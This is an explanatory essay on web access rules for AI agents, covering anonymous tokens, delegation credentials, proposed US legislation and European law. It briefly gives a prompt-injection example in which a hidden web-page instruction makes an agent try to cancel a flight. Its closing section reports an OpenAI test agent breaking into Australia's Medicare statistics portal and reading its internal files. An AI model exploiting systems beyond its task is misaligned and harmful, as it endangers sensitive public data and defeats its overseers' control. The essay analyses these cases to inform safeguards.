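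Whoever chooses the Anchors would then have a lot of power. In *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)*, Prosopo objects that no public rules govern who may issue tokens. It argues that if Cloudflare were the only large issuer at the start, PACT would amount to a barrier run by Cloudflare. Prosopo sells bot detection and gains if sites doubt that tokens are enough, but the rules it asks for do not exist yet. It also points out that Apple is not in the group, so Safari users might arrive without tokens.

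Mozilla replies that each site chooses its Moderator and each Moderator chooses its Anchors, so a new Anchor can start up without a dominant company's approval. It concedes that this "can't reverse the centralisation pressure the web already faces", but says PACT would not add to the lock-in.

The second claim is doubtful. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that Moderators benefit from size, because a large one sees more of how visitors behave and can enforce one limit across many sites. Large Anchors also protect privacy better, because an Endorsement hides its holder only among people with similar ones. The draft therefore suggests that browser makers might block Anchors and Moderators with too few users. A browser might then refuse to use a small library's Endorsements, even if the library was willing to vouch for its members and a site was willing to trust it. Most small sites would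 also probably accept their security company's list of Anchors, just as they accept its list of bots.

Some safeguards would make Mozilla's reply more convincing. Browser makers could publish the minimum size they require and apply it equally to their own companies' Anchors. An Anchor could also tell people why it turned them down and let them appeal.

### Anonymous credentials for bots

Bots that don't work for a particular user could also use these methods. In July 2026, Rescorla and Barnes published a second version of their draft on Anonymous Bot Authentication, which adapts PACT's design as an alternative to signatures that name the operator.

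A bot first registers with an Anchor, which might check that it belongs to a registered company or charge it $100. The bot can then use one Endorsement on any number of sites, but only once per site in a given period. This suits crawlers, which would otherwise need a new Endorsement for every site. By default, the site learns which Anchor vouched for the bot, so it can set a higher limit for bots from Anchors that check them thoroughly. It doesn't learn which of the Anchor's bots is visiting.

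This would partly protect the Consumer Reports bot that checks what price a shop shows an anonymous visitor, because the shop could not use the credential to single it out from the Anchor's other bots. But the shop could show all of those bots a different price from the one people see, and Rescorla and Barnes list separate content for bots among the uses their system supports. The bot would still need to look like a person to check the price people see.

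Anonymity also prevents sites from keeping lists of individual bots to block or admit, and prevents anyone from auditing what a particular bot did. Two bots can split the work by visiting different sites, and one bot can register several times if registration is easy. Rescorla and Barnes accept these drawbacks to make it harder for sites to discriminate against individual bots.

An anonymous credential can't help anyone trace an agent's operator, which matters most to a user when the agent does more than read, for example if it books the wrong hotel. An agent could use anonymous tokens to compare hotels, then a signature naming its operator to book one. The site would know whom to contact about a faulty booking but couldn't follow the user's earlier search.

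### What PACT is now

Engineers had discussed PACT for months before the announcement. Trouton (2025), of Google, proposed it for a December 2025 meeting of W3C's anti-fraud group. In May 2026, Cloudflare hosted a workshop in London, where participants made reducing the burden on users their top priority. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants counted AI agents in browsers as user agents, so the goal covers these agents too. The IETF then set up a mailing list for the work, but not a working group.

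PACT was still a design sketch when the companies announced it in June. On July 6, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, who work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, published three drafts under the name MoLE. One covers the architecture. *MoLE Protocols* defines two kinds of Endorsement and three kinds of Credential, and *MoLE HTTP Transport* describes how browsers and sites would exchange them. The drafts are detailed enough for others to find faults. Rescorla and Barnes, for example, noticed that one type of Endorsement might not work on more than one site, although their system needs it to.

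The IETF has not adopted any of the three drafts, and they expire on January 7, 2027, unless renewed. According to Prosopo, Microsoft began testing a setting called Automatic Verification in an early version of its Edge browser in August 2026. The setting lets someone who has solved a CAPTCHA on one site skip the CAPTCHA on another. This resembles the simplest use of PACT, but it appears to use older Privacy Pass technology, without an allowance that rises or falls with the visitor's behaviour.

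## Proposed rules for agents that carry a user's authority

After the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity, a website can still turn away an agent that its user has sent. Pattison and colleagues argue that websites should usually have to let these agents in. US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a law that would require the largest platforms to do so. Both proposals need a reliable way for an agent to prove that a user sent it and to show what that user allowed.

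### The case for a right to delegate

The argument starts from what people may already do, so it doesn't depend on AI agents having rights of their own:

1. A user is entitled to use a service, such as a newspaper archive that comes with a subscription.
2. Someone who acts for another person uses that person's entitlement and needs none of their own. A relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient, for example, exercises the patient's authority.
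3. Blocking the representative therefore blocks the person they represent.
4. A site may have good reason to refuse a human representative, who might get something free that they would otherwise have bought. An AI agent would never have been a customer, so the site loses no sale.
5. Sites should therefore presume that an authenticated agent may do what its user may do, within the user's instructions and any limits that apply to the user.

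A site could still refuse, but it would need a justification. Pattison and colleagues call this principle delegation and add two more.

Under the second rule, transparency, sites would disclose what they let agents do, what they block and why. Agents would identify themselves and the people who authorised them, because a site needs to check an authorisation before honouring it.

The third principle, proportional restriction, allows a site to restrict agents only because of a concrete risk and only by the least restrictive means. The evidence can come from past incidents or from safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to happen. A restriction then has to pass three tests. Suppose a ticket site bans all agents to stop touts:

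| Test | The ticket site's ban |
|---|---|
| Does it serve its stated aim? | Partly, since it stops the touts' agents that the site can detect |
| Would a milder measure work as well? | Probably, if the site can limit each customer to four tickets |
| Do the benefits outweigh the costs? | That depends on how many ordinary customers lose the use of their agents |

Pattison and colleagues think a site may restrict agents to control server costs, prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy or preserve forums meant for humans, but not to protect its competitive position or make it hard for customers to leave.

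This version of the paper came out in July 2026, so its account of US law includes the preliminary injunction against Perplexity but not the appeals court's decision to lift it. The CFAA is therefore less of an obstacle to agents like Comet than the paper describes, but its main complaint, that sites can block agents at will, still applies.

### Who benefits, who pays and how much traffic agents cause

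The fourth step of the argument is the easiest to dispute. An agent gains nothing from reading a newspaper, but its operator may gain data and revenue. Revenue alone is a poor reason to refuse an agent, since people also pay human assistants. On data, Pattison and colleagues reply that an agent exceeds its user's instructions if it also collects training material for its operator, so a site may block it. By the same reasoning, an operator should not store an article fetched for one subscriber and use it to answer other people's questions. But the newspaper cannot see what happens to the article, so it would have to trust the operator or arrange an audit.

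Agents can also replace paying customers. Suppose a company pays for ten employees to use an online accounting service, then has one employee's agent do the work of all ten. The service loses nine sales, even though the agent itself was never going to buy an account. Pattison and colleagues want their principles to cover this kind of business software too, but the claim that a site loses no sale looks doubtful there.

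On advertising, they compare agents to ad blockers. They suspect that lost ad income is not a good enough reason to ban agents, because the law lets people decide how their own browser displays a page. The comparison supports a reader's right to use such a tool, but it doesn't show that a site has to serve someone who does. Many news sites already refuse to show articles to people with an ad blocker.

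It also does not settle who pays for the articles. Pattison and colleagues expect licences and small payments to replace advertising, because an agent can judge whether a page is worth its price without taking up the user's time. So far, most publishers have earned little from either. If advertising collapses before these can replace it, the third principle would permit restrictions based on cost. That is a large exception, and a struggling newspaper could use it to justify much of the blocking that already happens.

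Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query can cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. Suppose a site's 10,000 daily users each open five pages, for a total of 50,000. If a tenth of them switch to agents that open 100 pages each, the total rises to 145,000. Pattison and colleagues reply that most of the load comes from training crawlers, which their principles do not protect. At one point in 2025, these crawlers made up to 32 times as many requests as agents and chatbots acting for users. This argument will become weaker as more people use agents. A better answer, which the principles already allow, is that a site could limit an agent's speed or charge for heavy use instead of banning it, since a person could not open 100 pages in a minute.

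A site can also object that it owns its servers and owes rivals no help. The US Supreme Court largely accepted that view of competition law in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Pattison and colleagues therefore want new legislation, and point out that the law has long protected other tools that come between a site and its user, such as screen readers.

Pattison and colleagues don't claim that agents should be able to take part everywhere. They consider their principles compatible with a March 2026 decision by Wikipedia volunteers to ban TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that had been editing and creating articles. Their reason is that hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the people who review edits.

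### A credential that links user, agent and permission

Web Bot Auth excludes delegation, so a valid signature doesn't show what a user allowed. Signed purchase mandates show this, but only for purchases. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential for any kind of task, built on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 already lets a person give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without sharing their password, and OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is.

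Suppose a user wants an agent to move them to an aisle seat on a flight they have booked:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are. It issues an ID token, a signed record of the user's identity.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider, or the operator's software does so automatically. The agent gets its own token, which describes it.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two tokens and lists what the agent may do.
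4. The agent presents the tokens to the airline.
5. The airline checks that they are genuine and still valid, and that the request is on the list.

The delegation token might contain the following, with invented field names and shortened codes:

```
{
  "user_token": "7c1e",
  "agent_token": "a90b",
  "allowed": ["view_booking", "change_seat"],
  "max_fee_eur": 30,
  "expires": "2026-12-05T18:00Z",
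  "check_if_revoked": "login.example/revoked"
}
```

If a hidden instruction on a web page causes the agent to try to cancel the flight, the airline's software rejects the request because cancelling isn't on the list of allowed actions. The token also gives the user evidence if the airline accepts a change the user had not allowed.

The usual alternatives are worse. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, reports that unmodified OAuth leads agents either to reuse the user's token, which makes them look like the user, or to hold a key with very broad access. Either way, it is hard to tell afterwards who did what.

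The list is difficult to write because most people would type something vague, such as "get me an aisle seat, but don't spend much". South and colleagues suggest that a language model turn this into exact rules, which the user checks before ordinary software enforces them. They warn that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. The rules work better for limiting access to resources, such as one booking or one folder, than for open-ended tasks. An agent can follow every rule in the token and still choose badly, for example by moving the user to an aisle seat beside the toilets.

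Agents can also pass work to other agents, which may pass it on again. *AI Identity* finds no standard ready for general use that lets every site along the way trace the permission back to the user. Research systems cover parts of the problem. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one, SUDP, in which the agent never holds the user's password. The user approves an exact description of an action, and a separate custodian checks the approval and carries out the action.

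### Proving that a user sent the agent without naming them

An airline needs to know who its passengers are, but a newspaper usually doesn't need to know who is reading it. Pattison and colleagues note that their transparency principle could take away this anonymity, so they suggest that when a user could have visited a site anonymously, the agent should show only that someone authorised it. Bandara and colleagues instead propose request headers that let an agent declare which human it represents.

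Suppose a public library's members can read a newspaper's archive for free, and one member wants an agent to search it for articles about an illness. The library gives each member a digital credential that contains their name, card number and expiry date. There are two ways to use the credential without revealing the member's name.

The simpler way is selective disclosure. The library computes a short code from each fact combined with a random number, and signs the codes. The member's software sends the newspaper the expiry date and the random number used with it. The newspaper recomputes the code and checks that it is one the library signed, but it can't work out the member's name from the other codes. It can still link the member's visits, because the library's signature is the same each time. If the newspaper and the library compared records, they could identify the member.

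A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) mentions proving that one is over 18 without giving a date of birth. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) applies the method to agents' requests. The member's software computes a proof

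π = Prove(pp, x, w)

where pp stands for settings that everyone shares, x is the statement the newspaper sees and w is the information that stays private. The newspaper checks π using only pp and x.

| In the statement (x), which the newspaper sees | In the private information (w), which it doesn't |
|---|---|
| A current member of this library authorised the visit | The member's name and card number |
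| The agent's public key | The member's signature on the permission |
| The agent may search and read the archive until 18:00 | Anything else in the credential |

The proof covers only this request, so it would not let the agent post a comment. PACT's tokens reveal less, since they show that an organisation vouched for the visitor but not that a user approved a task. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* describes a prototype, which shows that such a system can be built but not that newspapers and libraries would adopt it.

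If the agent misbehaves, the newspaper can block its key and perhaps find its operator, but it can't find the member. That seems acceptable for reading articles. The member's software can keep a copy of the permission, so the member can still show the operator what they asked for.

### The AI AGENT Act

On June 29, 2026, Senator Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* calls it the first proposed federal law on the power of AI agents. Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. The draft would apply to consumer platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. It would let their users appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings "on the same terms as a user".

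The agent's operator would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. It would also take on duties that no contract could waive. The agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, which would rule out paying more to buy from the operator's business partner. It could use the user's data only for the task, and it would have to keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

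The draft follows the three principles only in part:

| Principle | What the draft requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Large platforms must provide an interface for registered agents, equivalent to the one their own agents use | Smaller sites, which include most newspapers and shops |
| Transparency | A platform that refuses an agent on security or privacy grounds must give the operator a reason and report it to the FTC | Nobody has to tell the user |
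| Proportional restriction | Fees and limits must be in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of giving access | Whether lost advertising counts as a cost |

If a platform refuses an operator on security or privacy grounds, the operator would have 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft puts that number in brackets as provisional. The operator could appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary. Operators have far less recourse now when a site blocks them.

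The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not deal with agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does. The bill is written for agents that use a separate entrance, where a platform can set security rules and withdraw access. Users would be less able to watch the agent work there than on an ordinary page. The bill requires records of what the agent did but not of what the platform showed it, so a user might still not know why the agent chose a bad product.

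The draft also treats people who run an agent for their own use as operators, so someone with an open-source agent at home would have to register with the FTC before using it on a large platform's interface. The FTC could let people register by declaring that they comply, but even that might deter many. A short exemption for personal use would solve this.

The largest gap is liability. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. The bill doesn't specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the operator bears the loss. It would create a working group of agencies on mistakes and fraud by agents, but the group's task in the draft is to find ways to protect businesses and the government, with no mention of users.

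### What the FTC could do without a new law

Pattison and colleagues doubt that the FTC could create a general right of access on its own, because appeals courts overturned major FTC rules in 2025. But the agency can act against deceptive practices. If a site sells a subscription as full access but secretly blocks the customer's agent, the FTC could argue that the site left out information that would have affected the customer's decision to buy.

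A site could answer that charge by announcing the block, as Amazon did with its pop-up for users of Meta's Muse, so the deception rules can make sites disclose blocking but can't stop it.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by other benefits. This power could cover a block on agents that the site has announced. But a customer who can still buy printer paper by hand would have trouble showing substantial injury.

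Competition law might apply if a site changed its pages only to keep rival agents out. Pattison and colleagues cite a 1998 case in which a company redesigned its biopsy device so that competitors' needles no longer fitted. The site's owner would probably say it made the change for security, and a court would have to decide whether that was true.

### European and British rules on access

European and British laws give users narrower rights, mostly over data. The EU's Digital Markets Act covers large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Amazon's marketplace. These platforms must give users and their authorised third parties free and continuous access to the data those users provide or generate. An agent's operator could use this right to fetch a customer's order history, but the right doesn't entitle the agent to place an order.

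Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up "smart data" schemes for particular industries, modelled on the rules for payment accounts. A scheme can require companies to share a customer's data with an authorised third party and let that party act for the customer, for example by switching them to a cheaper tariff. This comes close to a right to delegate, but only in industries for which ministers write the regulations.

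Privacy law also discourages sites from giving agents access. An agent that reads a user's social media feed collects information about the user's friends, who have not agreed to it. Pattison and colleagues note that European privacy rules put pressure on sites to restrict scraping. A site that has to protect the friends' data has a legitimate reason to limit what the agent copies, even if the user could read every post.

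The EU is also building part of the technology for anonymous permission. Its digital identity law gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer people a digital wallet that lets them prove a single fact, such as their age. The wallets identify people, not agents, so someone would still have to add a way to link an agent to its user.

### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's own researchers, rather than an outside user, had told it to study spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned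 to the Medicare website.

OpenAI later explained that the agent, without an account or password, had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not tell the Australian agency that runs the portal until September 10, 83 days after the breach. The team wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice "unacceptable", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He ordered an urgent review. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports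 that the review would consider new laws and a possible referral to the police. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

The delegation principle would not have protected this agent. No member of the public may read the portal's internal files, so nobody could have authorised an agent to do so. The breach is also strong evidence of a concrete risk, which gives the government grounds to restrict agents. How far it should go depends on what each measure would achieve:

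| Response | Would it have prevented the breach? | What would ordinary users lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the portal | Yes, if someone had found the flaw in time | Nothing |
| Block every agent | Only if the portal recognised this one | Any use of agents to look up public statistics |
| Block OpenAI's agents until it fixes its controls | Only if the portal recognised this one | OpenAI's customers would have to use another agent or visit in person |
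| Make operators restrict and monitor their own test agents | Possibly, if the controls worked | Little or nothing |
| Set a short deadline for reporting breaches | No, but the agency could have repaired the portal weeks earlier | Nothing |

A permanent ban on agents would fail the proportionality test. Human hackers could also have exploited the flaw, an agent that didn't identify itself could evade the ban, and the portal exists to give the public information. Repairing the portal, controlling test agents and reporting breaches promptly would be more effective and barely affect users. A temporary block on OpenAI's agents would be easier to defend while investigators were still finding out which other systems the agent had reached, provided the agency announced the block and said what OpenAI had to do to have it lifted.

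Stricter rules would be reasonable for systems that hold patients' records. Capable agents may find flaws faster than a government can repair them, and a single breach could expose millions of people. Such a system could admit only agents that hold a patient's delegation credential, which would cover only that patient's record. This would limit what an agent could do after logging in normally, but it would not stop one that bypassed the login, as the agent in this case did.

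That requires someone to watch the agent while it works. Coker reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, when it was reviewing past misbehaviour by its models. The company had a record of what its agent did, but nobody there noticed the breach for almost two months.
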